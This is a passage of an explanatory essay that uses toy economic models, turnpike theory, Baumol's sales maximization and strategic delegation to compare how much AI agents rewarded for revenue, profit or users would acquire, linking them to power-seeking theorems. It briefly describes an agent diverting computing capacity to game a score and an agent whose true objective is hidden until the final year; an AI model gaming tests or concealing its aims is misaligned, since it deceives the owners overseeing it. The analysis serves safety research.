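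Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory, an older, related theory in economics that studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. They cite *Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie, 1976), which proves theorems of this kind for growing economies without uncertainty. The economist Paul Samuelson and two co-authors introduced the name in 1958. According to *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025), the three compared long-run growth to a drive between distant towns, where the fast road is worth taking even if it adds a few miles at each end.

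*Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal* (Radner, 1973) gives a version in which only the final state matters. Under certain conditions, every best path stays close to balanced growth, in which all stocks grow at the same rate, for all but a limited number of periods. That number doesn't increase with the length of the plan.

The theorem concerns a closed economy with constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles every output. Radner calls two other conditions the most restrictive. The function that scores final states must be homogeneous, which means multiplying all stocks by the same factor doesn't change how final states compare. Balanced growth must also be the only direction of growth that maximizes profit at the prices that support it.

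A small firm that can grow without limit can illustrate the idea. The firm starts with one server and one dataset and has ten years. Each year, each pair of one server and one dataset can produce two of each, three servers alone, or three datasets alone. In the last year, the firm can instead use each pair to serve customers on one of three plans. The firm scores the agent only on the last year's figures.

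| Plan | Users per pair | Revenue per pair | Profit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 300 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| Budget | 100 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Premium | 20 | $3,000 | $1,500 |

All three agents spend nine years producing both servers and datasets, which gives them 512 pairs. They differ only in the tenth year. The agent rewarded for users chooses the free plan and gets 153,600 users, the one rewarded for revenue chooses the budget plan and takes in $2.56 million, and the one rewarded for profit chooses the premium plan and makes a $768,000 profit.

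An agent told to finish with as many servers as possible would also produce both for nine years, then switch to servers alone and finish with 1,536. Switching a year earlier would leave the firm with at most 1,152 items in total, because producing both doubles the total each year, while specializing multiplies it by at most 1.5. The same comparison rules out a second specialized year however long the plan is. This is a simple case of the value-loss method that McKenzie uses, which puts prices on stocks and shows how much value a path loses by staying away from the turnpike.

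The shared path depends on the company ignoring everything before the final year. If it rewards the agent throughout, the reward itself helps determine where the turnpike is. Trélat and Zuazua prove a modern version for systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic running cost, which the agent must be able to steer between any two states. At time t in a plan of length T, the distance from the turnpike is at most a constant times

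e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))

where ν is a positive number that doesn't depend on T or on where the plan starts and ends. The bound is therefore small except near the beginning and the end. The turnpike is the steady state with the lowest running cost, so agents with different running costs can have different turnpikes. Similarly, when the company rewards the earlier firm's agent every year, a patient agent settles at National for revenue and at Regional for profit.

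Free, general-purpose resources strictly benefit an agent whether it is rewarded for revenue, profit or user count, and an agent with any of these objectives has no reason to refuse even a specialized resource if it is free. So if an agent rewarded for profit stops acquiring resources before one rewarded for revenue does, the explanation must be what it would have to pay or give up to get more.

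## How much a revenue, profit or user-count maximizer acquires

The cost of a resource affects an agent differently depending on whether it is rewarded for revenue, profit or users. A small pricing model, invented for illustration and not taken from any of the papers, shows how large the difference can be.

A firm sells a subscription for p dollars a year, with p between 0 and 2. It rents K units of capital, such as servers, for $1 per unit per year. Its figures for the year are

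users = 20√K × (2 − p)

revenue = p × users

profit = revenue − K

A higher price deters users, and at $2 nobody subscribes. More capital attracts users, but the firm has to quadruple its capital to double its users. The only cost of serving users is the rent.

### Price and capital under each measure

An agent rewarded for profit can choose the price first. Revenue is 20√K × p(2 − p), and p(2 − p) is highest at p = 1, where it equals 1. Profit at that price is 20√K − K. One more unit of capital adds about 10/√K dollars to revenue and $1 to the rent, so the agent rents more until 10/√K = 1, at K = 100.

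An agent rewarded for revenue also charges $1, but another unit of capital always adds to revenue. If the firm has to break even, the agent rents capital until the rent equals revenue, at K = 20√K, which gives K = 400. The last unit brings in only 50 cents, and the agent covers the loss with the surplus from earlier units.

An agent rewarded for users can gain them by renting capital or cutting the price, but a price below $1 leaves less money for rent. If it spends all its revenue on rent, K = 20√K × p(2 − p), so √K = 20p(2 − p) and the number of users is 400p(2 − p)². The derivative of p(2 − p)² is (2 − p)(2 − 3p), which is zero at p = 2/3 and at p = 2, where there are no users. The agent therefore charges about 67 cents and rents about 316 units of capital.

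| Reward | Price | Capital | Users | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $1.00 | 100 | 200 | $200 | $100 |
| Revenue, if the firm must break even | $1.00 | 400 | 400 | $400 | $0 |
| Users, if the firm must break even | $0.67 | 316 | 474 | $316 | $0 |

The revenue agent has the most capital because it has the highest revenue and spends all of it on renting capital. Capital is the firm's only expense, so no agent that breaks even can rent more units than it has dollars of revenue.

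In other markets the two agents acquire the same amount. Suppose everyone who wants the service would pay up to $1 but no more, so the firm has 20√K users at any price up to $1. Cutting the price below $1 wins no more users, so the user-count agent also charges $1 and rents 400 units.

The order can even reverse. For example, a firm might have 100 customers who will each pay $10, and need 200 units of capital, rented at $1 each, to serve them. Each further unit attracts one user who will never pay. A revenue agent has no reason to rent more than 200 units, while a user-count agent spends the remaining $800 of revenue on rent and ends up with 1,000 units.

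### Who pays the rent

If someone else paid the rent, the revenue and user-count agents would always gain from more capital, because neither measure counts cost. Revenue at a price of $1 is 20√K, and the user-count agent would give the service away and have 40√K users. Both grow without limit as K increases. Profit, which does count cost, falls once K passes 100 and is negative once K passes 400.

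A partial subsidy has a similar but smaller effect. Suppose an investor contributes $300 a year, which doesn't count as revenue. The revenue agent can now rent until K = 20√K + 300, which gives K = 900. At that point the firm takes in $600 and spends both that and the subsidy on rent.

The user-count agent divides the money between capital and lower prices. At the best mix, a dollar spent on rent, net of the revenue it brings in, adds as many users as a dollar given up through price cuts. This condition is √K = 10(2 − p)². Combined with the firm's budget, it gives a price of about 42 cents, about 631 units of capital and about 796 users.

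The profit agent still rents 100 units. The investor's money doesn't change what the next unit would bring in or what it would cost.

The revenue and user-count agents therefore have a reason to look for grants and investors even when the firm is larger than its owners want. At 400 units, a dollar of outside money lets the revenue agent rent two more units, because each brings in 50 cents towards its own rent. A profit agent has this reason to seek funding only if it can't yet afford its 100 units.

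### Baumol's sales maximizer

In *On the Theory of Expansion of the Firm*, William Baumol (1972) writes that economists who have watched businesses at work "come away impressed with the extent of management's occupation with growth". He had already proposed a model in which a large firm behaves much like the revenue agent. Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, traces the model to an exchange of letters with the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. In January 1958, Baumol wrote that the best generalization he could find was that firms maximize the value of their sales, provided profits don't fall below a preset minimum.

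Baumol used "sales" to mean revenue in dollars, not the number of goods sold. He argued that falling sales weaken a firm's hold on its market and drive away customers, retailers and suppliers of capital. He also argued that managers have personal reasons to prefer size, because their pay and the range of activities they control depend more directly on size than on profit.

In the pricing model, the minimum profit limits how much the revenue agent acquires. If the owners insist on $75 a year, the agent needs 20√K − K to be at least 75, so it stops at 225 units. If they insist on $100, only K = 100 meets the minimum, so the revenue and user-count agents both make the same choice as the profit agent. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, argues that strong competition has this effect, because a firm under enough pressure must maximize profit just to earn a normal return.

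Haveman and De Bartolo (1968), in *The Revenue Maximization Oligopoly Model*, state Baumol's model more generally. The firm chooses its output x and its advertising budget a. D(x, a) is the price at which it can sell x units after spending a on advertising, C(x) is the cost of production and A(a) is the cost of advertising. The firm maximizes

x × D(x, a)

subject to the condition that

x × D(x, a) − C(x) − A(a) ≥ π

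where π is the minimum acceptable profit. At the best mix, the last dollar spent on advertising adds as much revenue as the last dollar spent on production. The firm spends any profit above π on raising revenue further.

A revenue maximizer doesn't necessarily acquire more of everything. Haveman and De Bartolo compare their result with that of an earlier version of the model, in which extra output costs nothing. When extra output does cost money, the firm produces less, charges more and spends the savings on advertising. The subscription firm's revenue agent would also raise its price, from $1 to about $1.12, if each user cost 40 cents a year to serve. For a given amount of capital, the higher price would reduce revenue very little, and serving fewer users would leave more money for rent.

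Jorgenson (1967), in *The Theory of Investment Behavior*, rejected the view that economists needed broader motives than profit to explain how firms invest, arguing that econometric studies of costs and production overwhelmingly supported the profit-based theory. That dispute is about what managers want, but a company that rewards an agent for revenue has supplied the motive. Baumol's model may therefore describe the agent's optimal policy even if it describes few human managers.

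### Profit as a means to revenue

In a later version of the model, Baumol had the firm maximize the growth rate of its sales. Chirat explains that profit then becomes a means to growth rather than only a constraint. Machlup points out that this automatically limits growth, because expansion can reduce the profits the firm needs to pay for further expansion.

Suppose the subscription firm starts with $25 and must pay each year's rent in advance, out of the previous year's revenue. Both the revenue agent and the profit agent charge $1. The revenue agent puts everything it earns into the next year's rent, while the profit agent keeps only what it needs to rent 100 units and pays the rest to the owners.

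| Year | Revenue agent's capital | Profit agent's capital | Profit agent's payment to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | $0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | $100 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | $100 |
| 4 | 283 | 100 | $100 |
| 5 | 336 | 100 | $100 |
| 10 | 398 | 100 | $100 |

For the first two years, nobody could tell the agents apart by their capital. The first visible difference is the payment to the owners at the end of year 2. In a 1965 passage that Chirat quotes, the economist Carl Kaysen similarly concluded that human managers who maximize growth would generally retain more earnings and pay lower dividends than those who maximize profit.

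### The cost of capital

Standard investment theory starts from a firm that maximizes its present value, which is the discounted total of its receipts minus its spending. In Jorgenson's version, the firm adds capital until the extra revenue from one more unit equals the unit's user cost:

user cost = q(r + δ) − the yearly rise in q

Here q is the price of a unit, r is the interest rate and δ is the share of the capital that wears out each year. Reed College's *Investment Notes* describe the user cost as the rate at which a firm would rent capital to itself. This rate has to cover the interest the owner could have earned elsewhere and the wear on the equipment. If a server costs $4, the interest rate is 5%, a fifth of the server wears out each year and server prices are steady, its user cost is $4 × (0.05 + 0.20) = $1 a year, the same as the rent in the pricing model.

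If the user cost doubles to $2, all three agents cut their capital to a quarter. The profit agent goes from 100 units to 25, the revenue agent from 400 to 100 and the user-count agent from 316 to 79. The revenue and user-count agents cut back only because their money buys less, so with unlimited funding they would ignore the higher price. A tax on computing power could therefore restrain an agent rewarded for users while the firm's budget is tight, but have no effect once an investor provides ample funding.

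Jorgenson also derives a form of instrumental convergence. If a firm takes market prices and interest rates as given, owners with different preferences about when to consume will choose the same production plan. An owner who wants to spend everything this year and one who is saving for retirement both want the plan that gives the firm the highest present value. That plan uses a finite amount of capital, beyond which another unit would make both owners poorer.

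This depends on the owners wanting the total rather than a ratio. Jorgenson notes that some economists had proposed that firms instead maximize the rate of return on their capital. In the pricing model, when capital is priced at $1 per unit, profit per unit of capital is 20/√K − 1, which is $1 with 100 units, $3 with 25 units and $19 with a single unit. An agent rewarded for this ratio would shrink the firm as far as the company allowed.

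### Patience and durable capital

Renting lets an agent choose its capital afresh every year, but buying means paying now for revenue that arrives later. Suppose one unit costs $1 today and brings in g dollars in every later year, without ever wearing out. Its present value to an agent rewarded for profit is

−1 + gγ + gγ² + gγ³ + … = −1 + gγ/(1 − γ)

The purchase is worthwhile if gγ/(1 − γ) exceeds 1, or equivalently if g exceeds (1 − γ)/γ. The unit must therefore return more than 11.1 cents a year at γ = 0.9, but only more than 1.01 cents at γ = 0.99. As with the advertising campaign, an agent rewarded for revenue or users ignores the purchase price unless the money would bring in more revenue or users if spent on something else.

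If a unit wears out at a rate δ, the threshold for profit becomes (1 − γ)/γ + δ. This is Jorgenson's user cost for a unit priced at $1, with (1 − γ)/γ as the interest rate. A more patient agent has a lower interest rate, but it still has to replace worn-out equipment.

Suppose the subscription firm buys its capital at $1 a unit instead of renting it, and has enough money to buy as much as the agent chooses. The price of a subscription stays at $1. The profit agent acquires capital until 10/√K falls to the threshold.

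| Agent's patience | Capital that never wears out | Capital of which 20% wears out each year |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 8,100 | 1,033 |
| γ = 0.99 | 980,100 | 2,265 |
| γ approaching 1 | No limit | 2,500 |

Rewarding an agent for profit doesn't guarantee modest acquisition. A patient profit agent that can buy lasting assets may seek thousands of times more capital than a revenue agent that relies on rented capital and its own income. The original model had a finite optimum because the firm had to pay rent every year, however patient the agent was.

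### Deadlines

Many training and evaluation setups give an agent a fixed period, called an episode, after which nothing counts. If the agent doesn't discount, a $1 unit bought with T years left is worth buying only if it earns back more than $1 before the episode ends, which requires g to exceed 1/T. A unit that returns 15 cents a year earns 75 cents in five years and $1.50 in ten, so it is worth buying with ten years left but not with five.

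*Optimal Economic Growth Problems with High Values of Total Factor Productivity* (Huong, 2020) works out the best plan for an economy over a fixed period. Each unit of capital produces A units of output a year, and a planner divides the output between consumption and new capital to maximize total discounted consumption. For a firm, consumption corresponds to money paid out to the owners.

The planner discounts at a rate λ, and capital per worker shrinks at a rate σ because the workforce is growing, which has the same effect as depreciation. If A is less than σ + λ, the planner should never invest. If A is greater, the answer depends on a critical length of time:

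ρ = ln(A/(A − σ − λ))/(σ + λ)

The planner should invest all output while more than ρ years remain and consume all output after that, because new capital would no longer have time to produce as much as was invested in it.

Huong illustrates this with A = 0.4, σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, for which ρ is about 4.6 years. Over a four-year period, the planner never invests. Over eight years, it invests everything for the first 3.4 years, and capital per worker grows to about 2.8 times its starting level. Over twenty years, capital per worker grows to about 101 times that level. The objective, the technology and the discount rate are the same in all three cases.

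A short episode limits acquisition less when the agent can profit from a resource immediately. A profit agent that rents servers and earns revenue from them in the same year maximizes its profit by renting 100 units, even if the episode lasts one year. Short episodes also limit the revenue agent by leaving it less time to build up funds, so the agent that started with $25 reaches only 200 units in a three-year episode.

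### Rewards on what is left at the end

A company can unintentionally weaken the effect of a deadline by giving the agent credit for the firm's final assets. Suppose the reward is total profit plus the resale value of the firm's equipment. A unit that costs $1 and will sell for 90 cents at the end needs to earn only a little over 10 cents before then, so the agent may buy it with a year or two left.

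How much the agent borrows also depends on how its assets are measured. Machlup lists the growth of equity, which is what a firm owns minus what it owes, among the things a firm might maximize. Borrowing $1 million to buy servers leaves equity unchanged at first, so an agent rewarded for equity gains only if the servers earn more than they cost. A reward for total assets that ignores debts would count the loan itself as a gain, like an unrepaid loan in the ledger model. The agent should then borrow as much as anyone will lend it.

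As in the turnpike example, an agent rewarded only for its final number of users doesn't pursue users until the last year. In the firm that starts with $25 and pays each year's rent in advance, it charges $1 for the first nine years and spends all its revenue on capital. The revenue agent does the same, so a company checking on the user-count agent in year 9 would see a firm run for revenue. In year 10 it has 398 units of capital and no future rent to save for, so it charges nothing and gets about 798 users.

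### Targets and caps

Setting a target that the agent can meet doesn't by itself limit how much it acquires. Suppose the price is fixed at $1 and the agent earns a single reward if the firm has at least 200 users. The firm needs 100 units of capital to meet the target, but if it only has to break even, any amount from 100 to 400 earns the same reward. As with the aquifer, even a tiny penalty for each unit would make 100 the only optimal choice.

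The charge works less well when the agent can't be sure of meeting the target. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a bad year, in which the firm gets half its usual number of users. With 100 units of capital the agent has a 90% chance of meeting the target, and with 400 it is certain to. If the firm can cover a $200 loss in a bad year, the agent will rent 400 units, as many as the revenue agent rented with no target, unless the total charge for the extra 300 exceeds a tenth of the reward.

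A profit target also leaves a range of choices. At a price of $1, the firm can earn at least $75 with anything from 25 to 225 units, so an agent with a second goal can pursue it within that range. Galbraith described large corporations similarly. In Chirat's summary, he argued that low earnings expose managers to outside interference, but earnings above a certain level add little to their independence, so once managers have secured that level, they pursue the fastest possible growth in sales. The profit target is easy to meet, and the second goal determines how much the firm acquires.

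Unlike an all-or-nothing target, a cap on the reward still lets the agent benefit from every improvement below the cap. If the company stops rewarding revenue above $300, the revenue agent needs 225 units to reach the cap. Without a charge for units, renting more would neither raise nor lower its reward.

The company could instead cap server rentals. A limit of 150 units doesn't affect the profit agent, which would rent only 100 anyway. The revenue and user-count agents both rent all 150, and the user-count agent then spends the firm's remaining surplus on cutting the price to about 38 cents. It ends up with about 397 users, compared with 474 without the cap. If it could buy customer data or hire sales staff, it might spend the surplus on those instead, so a company that wants to limit acquisition in general would have to cap more than servers.

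### Profit plus something else

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an AI agent that values both its firm's profit and a score that the owners don't care about. The agent might raise this score by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. It divides a fixed amount of computing capacity between useful work and raising the score. It diverts capacity to the score until the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit equals the gain in its score.

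The same trade-off can raise the amount an agent acquires. Suppose the subscription firm's agent values profit plus a score of 30 × ln(1 + b/10), where b is the number of units of capital it diverts. If the firm's capital is fixed at 100 units, the agent diverts about 17 of them. If it can also choose how much to rent, it keeps 100 units for the business and rents another 20 for the score. Profit falls from $100 to $80, and anyone who believed the agent was maximizing profit would find the extra capital hard to explain.

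Pinter also asks whether firms would invest in the right amount of AI capacity. The amount that maximizes a firm's profit may be finite and still be wrong for everyone else. Diversion raises the risk of a loss that every firm shares, and each owner ignores the effect of its own investment on that risk. In the one-sector model, owners can therefore invest more than is good for people as a whole. With two sectors, they can invest too little in one of them, because expanding it would encourage agents in the other to do more useful work.

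### Objective structures compared

The table gives the optimal amount of capital for different versions of the subscription firm. The firm rents its capital at $1 a unit, except where the table mentions purchases.

| Objective | What limits acquisition | Optimal capital |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | The cost of the next unit | 100 |
| Discounted profit, with lasting capital bought at $1 a unit | The agent's impatience | 8,100 at γ = 0.9; 980,100 at γ = 0.99 |
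| Total profit over a fixed episode, with capital bought at $1 a unit and no resale value | The time left to earn back the price | Only units that return more than 1/T a year |
| Profit per unit of capital | The ratio falls as the firm grows | The smallest amount allowed |
| Revenue, with a minimum profit of $75 | The minimum profit | 225 |
| Revenue, if the firm must break even | Available money | 400 |
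| Users, if the firm must break even | Available money, part of which goes on lower prices | 316 |
| Revenue or users, with $300 a year from outside | Available money | 900 for revenue, 631 for users |
| Revenue or users, with unlimited funding | Nothing | No finite optimum |
| Users in year 10 only, starting with $25 | The revenue of earlier years | 398 by year 10 |
| At least 200 users at a price of $1, with no uncertainty | Nothing between 100 units and the break-even point | Any amount from 100 to 400 |
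| The same target with a tiny charge for capital | The charge | 100 |
| The same target and charge, with a one-in-ten chance of a bad year | The risk of missing the target | 400, if the firm can cover the loss |
| Any of the three measures, with at most 150 units and a break-even rule | The cap, except for profit | 100 for profit, 150 for revenue or users |

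## Where the assumptions fail in real markets

The subscription firm in the pricing model knew its demand curve, faced no rivals and could give up any server at the end of the year. The power-seeking theorems rely on similar simplifications. Some simplifications exaggerate an agent's reasons to acquire resources, but others leave out reasons it would have in a real market.

### Hidden information

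Turner and colleagues assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that it can predict the result of every action, and Tarsney assumes that it knows the probability of every chance event. An agent running a business can't see its rivals' plans or tell which subscribers are about to cancel.

When an agent can't observe the full state of the market, a modeller can treat the agent's beliefs as the state, such as "a 70% chance that demand is strong". But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and Turner and colleagues' results cover only finite environments. The modeller also can't freely reassign rewards among beliefs, because the reward for a belief is an average of the rewards for the situations it covers. Turner and Tadepalli avoid part of the problem by allowing permutations to act on what the agent observes instead of on the underlying states.

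Hidden information gives the agent a reason to acquire data. Suppose an asset costs $100 and will be worth $150 if demand is strong or $60 if it is weak, with equal chance. An agent rewarded for profit gains $5 on average by buying it. If a survey could reveal demand first, the agent would buy only when demand was strong, gaining $50 half the time, or $25 on average. The survey is therefore worth up to $20 to this agent, and nothing to one that can already see demand.

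Limited knowledge also makes some resources less useful. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two outcomes, or right, where it can reach three, but two of those three each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). For most reward functions, an optimal agent has at least as much POWER on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so in practice it can achieve more on the left. Similarly, a firm gains little from a library of patents if its agent can't work out how to use them.

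### Chance events and broken symmetry

Turner and colleagues' main results require an exact symmetry. The firm that can wind down, stay Small, go Regional or go National has this symmetry because each choice leads to one permanent state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make Theorem 6.13's requirement hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets to future work.

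Suppose outages interrupt the firm's service 10% of the time when it is Small, 20% when it is Regional and 30% when it is National. Outage is a fifth state with its own reward. In the long run, a Small firm spends 90% of its time in Small and 10% in Outage, while a closed firm spends all its time in Wound Down. No swap of states turns one pattern into the other, so neither Theorem 6.13 nor Corollary 6.14 applies.

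Most ways of assigning rewards may still favor trading. If the five rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a patient agent trades under 88 of the 120 possible assignments, compared with 90 without outages. If the rewards are 100, 99, 98, 1 and 0, it trades under only 66. A firm that alternates between two states earns an average of their rewards, so it is less likely to beat a permanent state with a high reward. Gallow's finding that agents with random desires tend to leave less to chance has a similar explanation.

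The effect of outages on a named objective depends on how they change the firm's accounts. Suppose the firm earns nothing during an outage but still pays its costs. National still brings in the most revenue, averaging $14 million a year, so an agent rewarded for revenue expands as far as before. But Regional now loses $600,000 a year, while Small makes $100,000, so an agent rewarded for profit stays Small. Without the outages, it would have chosen Regional.

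### Patience and reversible purchases

Theorem 6.13, Corollary 6.14 and the conjecture about resource accumulation all concern agents that are perfectly or almost perfectly patient. A firm that pays interest on its debts is less patient, so a profit maximizer usually buys less durable capital. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER than another at γ = 1 still does when γ is close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the environment.

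Another of their results makes patience a weaker reason to acquire things. If an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, with certainty, their POWER differs by at most

(highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) × (1 − γ)

Suppose a firm can rent a server at the start of any month and cancel at the start of the next. Having the server gives it almost no more POWER than not having it, because it can get one whenever it needs one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. The firm might still rent the server to serve this month's customers, but it has little reason to rent it just to keep its options open.

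The result doesn't cover purchases that the firm can't undo. These can change its POWER a great deal, in either direction.

### Waiting to buy

Suppose the firm can wait a year before deciding whether to buy the $100 asset. By then it will know whether the asset is worth $150 or $60, and the price will still be $100. Waiting has the same effect as the survey, so the firm gains $25 on average by waiting, compared with $5 by buying now. In this case, the firm keeps its options open by not acquiring the asset.

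Waiting has an advantage because the firm can't undo the purchase. If the firm could return the asset for a full refund, buying now would also gain $25. If it could resell the asset for $80, buying now would gain $15. With no refund or resale, buying now is better only if the price is below $60, when the purchase can't lose money.

Economists call the opportunity to make such a purchase a real option, by analogy with a financial contract that gives its holder the right to buy a share later. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), worked out when a firm should make an irreversible investment whose value and cost both change unpredictably. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, waiting until the project was worth twice its cost could be best.

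Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their basic model, the cost is fixed, and the firm should invest once the project's value reaches β/(β − 1) times that cost. If the interest rate and the rate of income lost by waiting are both r, then

β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2r/σ²)

where σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates in a year. With r at 4% and σ at 20%, β is 2, so the project must be worth twice its cost. At a σ of 40%, it must be worth about 3.7 times its cost. A firm in an unpredictable market may therefore turn down many investments that would be profitable on average.

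This reasoning applies to profit but not necessarily to revenue or user count. Suppose the asset will bring in either $150 or $60 in revenue, depending on demand. If the firm has plenty of money, an agent rewarded for revenue would buy the asset in either case, so it has no reason to wait. If the firm has only $100, the agent might wait because it could spend the money on something else. For example, if another purchase would always bring in $80, buying the asset now yields $105 on average, while waiting to learn the demand before choosing yields $115. The same calculation works for user count if the revenue figures are replaced with numbers of users.

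An agent that values flexibility may still acquire a lot, but it will prefer cash and rights to buy things later. If a seller demanded an immediate answer on the $100 asset, an agent rewarded for profit would pay up to $20 for the right to decide in a year. Keeping options open is therefore more strongly linked to gathering money and contracts than to gathering factories.

If a rival might buy the asset first, the expected gain from waiting falls below $25. The agent should buy immediately if the rival is more than 80% likely to do so.

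### Rivals who respond to the objective

A modeller can include rivals in Turner and colleagues' single-agent model by giving them fixed rules for responding to what the agent does. The theorems assume these rules stay the same when the agent's reward changes. But if rivals know what the agent is trying to maximize, changing its objective can change how they behave.

Economists have studied this possibility as strategic delegation. John Vickers (1985) showed that a firm's owners could make more profit by giving their manager a goal other than profit. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) worked out which mix of profit and revenue owners would choose as the manager's goal if they cared only about profit themselves.

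Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to make. The price is $40 minus $1 for each unit the two firms produce, and each unit costs $10 to make. A firm run by a profit-maximizing agent produces (30 − q)/2 units, where q is the other firm's output. If profit-maximizing agents run both firms, each firm produces 10 units and earns $100.

Now one company gives profit a weight of 40% and revenue a weight of 60%. Its agent therefore maximizes revenue minus 40% of costs, as if each unit cost only $4. The agent produces more, and its rival responds by producing less. The table shows the results.

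| Objectives | Output | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms reward profit | 10 each | $20 | $100 each |
| One firm rewards the mixture, the other profit | 14 and 8 | $18 | $112 and $64 |
| Both firms reward the mixture | 12 each | $16 | $72 each |

Each company earns more by rewarding a mixture of profit and revenue, whatever the other firm does, but both would earn more if neither did. If each unit of output requires a unit of capital, competition increases the capital each firm acquires by a fifth. Even an agent rewarded only for revenue would earn its owners about $111 against a profit maximizer. A company that cares only about profit may therefore have good reason to reward its agent for revenue.

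In Vickers's version, as *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) presents it, the manager maximizes profit plus a bonus for each unit sold. If each customer buys one unit, this is a bonus for each user. In the example, a bonus of $6 per unit has the same effect as the 60% weight on revenue.

*Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) studies managers who care about profit and their firm's share of total sales. Market share resembles user count, except that it also rises when a rival loses customers. Ritz finds that share-based rewards serve each firm's owners better than rewards for revenue or output, and lead to less intense competition. In the example above, if both firms used the best share-based reward, each would produce about 11.6 units and earn about $79. Such a reward makes an agent more aggressive but harder for a rival's owners to manipulate.

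Some companies do pay managers this way. Ritz quotes 2004 shareholder documents in which General Motors and Ford tied executives' bonuses partly to market share, and Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch listed it among the factors they considered. Merrill Lynch said its programme aimed at "maximizing shareholder value". Ritz calls this evidence suggestive but selective, and the companies may have had other reasons for their choice. In *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, Chopin tested the predictions of such a model on pay data and failed to confirm them.

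### When the effect disappears or reverses

The company in the example gains only because its rival cuts production from 10 units to 8. If the rival didn't know about the new objective and kept making 10, the agent would produce 13 units and earn $91, less than it would have earned by maximizing profit. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know one another's contracts, and suggest that managers who didn't would learn them over time. Ritz notes that other economists have criticized this assumption. A company can announce what it rewards its AI agent for, but it can also change the reward secretly, so rivals may not believe the announcement.

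The owners must also have a reason not to fix output directly. If both companies ordered their agents to make 10 units, neither could influence the other's agent by changing its own agent's objective. Fershtman and Judd argue that owners who are uncertain about demand will want a manager who can respond to it. Hidden information is therefore part of the reason owners delegate.

The number of firms matters too. If n identical firms choose their output and there is no uncertainty about costs, Fershtman and Judd's model gives revenue a weight of

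(n − 1)(a/c − 1)/(n² + 1)

where a is the price at which nobody buys and c is the cost of a unit. With the figures above, the weight is 60% for two or three firms, 27% for ten and 3% for a hundred. It is zero for a monopolist, which has no rivals to influence. Competition from many small firms therefore gives owners little reason to reward anything but profit, and it is also the setting in which Tarsney expects power-seeking results to predict least.

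With two firms, the effect reverses if they compete by setting prices for similar but not identical products. Suppose each firm sells 43 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's price. Each unit again costs $10. If both agents maximize profit, each charges $21, sells 22 units and earns $242. In Fershtman and Judd's equilibrium, each firm gives profit a weight of 115% and revenue a weight of −15%. Each agent then charges $22, sells 21 units and earns $252.

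In this market, a firm that raises its price encourages its rival to do the same, so both owners want less aggressive agents. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) also finds that delegation moves firms that choose quantities closer to perfect competition and firms that choose prices closer to collusion.

The reversal also depends on what the reward can include. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) shows that price and quantity competition lead to the same outcome if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives. With simple demand and costs, owners need only reward managers for a combination of their own firm's profit and its rival's. Fershtman and Judd rule out such rewards partly because paying a manager to increase a competitor's profit could be illegal.

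Which case applies depends on what a firm commits to first. Ritz suggests treating a car maker's output as a choice of capacity, perhaps followed by price competition. A cloud provider is similar because it must build data centres before it can sell computing power, so rewarding its agent partly for revenue could pay off. A software firm that can serve any number of customers and change its prices overnight is closer to the second case.

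Owners can also influence rivals through other features of an agent. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms whose pricing algorithms learn to undercut each other. The algorithms always end up charging the low price, but each firm chooses how fast its own algorithm learns. If charging the low price adds more profit against a high-price rival than against a low-price one, a firm always does better with a faster algorithm. If it adds more against a low-price rival, a fast algorithm also speeds up the rival's price cuts, so both firms may prefer slower algorithms. In one example, a firm whose rival learns at a speed of 1 does best at a speed of about 0.91. The algorithms may therefore compete less aggressively even though each firm wants only profit.

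### Holding costs, antitrust and liability

Storage and security costs, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leaves out, weaken the case for acquiring resources. The law can weaken it further.

Under competition law, a firm can lose options as it grows. A dominant firm may break the law by using exclusive contracts that would be legal for a small one. If the firm's agent wins enough customers to make the firm dominant, some of the agent's earlier plans are no longer lawful. The larger firm then lacks some options the smaller firm had, so the argument that extra options can't hurt an agent doesn't apply.

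The law also limits how a firm can grow. In the United States, the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking competition rules. A penalty can change an agent's behaviour only if it affects the measure the company rewards.

Suppose buying a rival would add $3 million to a firm's revenue this year and $400,000 to its profit, with a 10% chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, which exceeds the added profit, so an agent rewarded for profit won't buy the rival. An agent rewarded for revenue or user count will, provided the firm can pay the fine, because a fine reduces neither. If a court ordered the firm to sell the rival, the firm would lose the revenue, profit and customers that came with it.

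Liability for damage works similarly, but its effect also depends on how much the firm owns. If the firm in the example has only $1 million, it can't pay more than that, so the expected loss to its owners is $100,000 and buying the rival looks profitable. Economists call this the judgement-proof problem. A company can avoid it by subtracting the full penalty from the agent's reward, including any part the firm couldn't pay.

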